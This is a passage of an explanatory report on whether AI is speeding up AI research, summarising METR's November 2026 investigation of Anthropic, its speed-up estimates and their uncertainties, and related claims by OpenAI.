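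OpenAI makes a similar claim in *Research acceleration*, which says that "according to our measurements" the company has built a research intern, meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. OpenAI itself set this goal and judged whether it had met it. People also still have to choose the research questions, so the claim is compatible with weak links that strongly limit progress.

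### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence so far is a report METR published on 5 November 2026, after eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times.

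The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the result quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's figure is higher than earlier ones partly because METR included unreleased models. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 times in its document on the Haiku 5.5 model. In its document on Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic put it at 1.5 times or more, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi.

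METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. On these figures, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. People still direct the work and mostly use AI as an assistant.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers in informal polls, saying the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regards these answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and because they describe individual productivity rather than the company's pace.

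If the twelvefold figure were true, research effort would have risen 12-fold and the pace only 1.7-fold, which implies a λ of about 0.2. Staff have probably overestimated the benefit, but a low λ may explain part of the gap. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts something like this because adding more AI agents to a problem brings more repetition and waste, keeping progress closer to linear than explosive.

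A doubled pace also does not show that progress can sustain its own acceleration. A one-off increase in research effort could also double the pace, but rising difficulty would then gradually slow it down. The two cases look alike for a while and differ only in whether later models speed up research enough to keep the pace rising. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

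Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could help others accelerate. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to know by how much.

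METR is more independent than the companies, although it relied on Anthropic for its data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies let it use their models for free. It also reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration, so the company had not simply been exaggerating its progress.

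METR acknowledges that the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. The index may also exaggerate the improvement, since it covers tasks that are easy to check. Cunningham and his co-authors distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. A company can test a faster algorithm within hours, so AI might accelerate that kind of work long before it gets much better at running a clinical trial or managing a factory. In their model, AI research could then speed itself up without a similar acceleration in economic growth.
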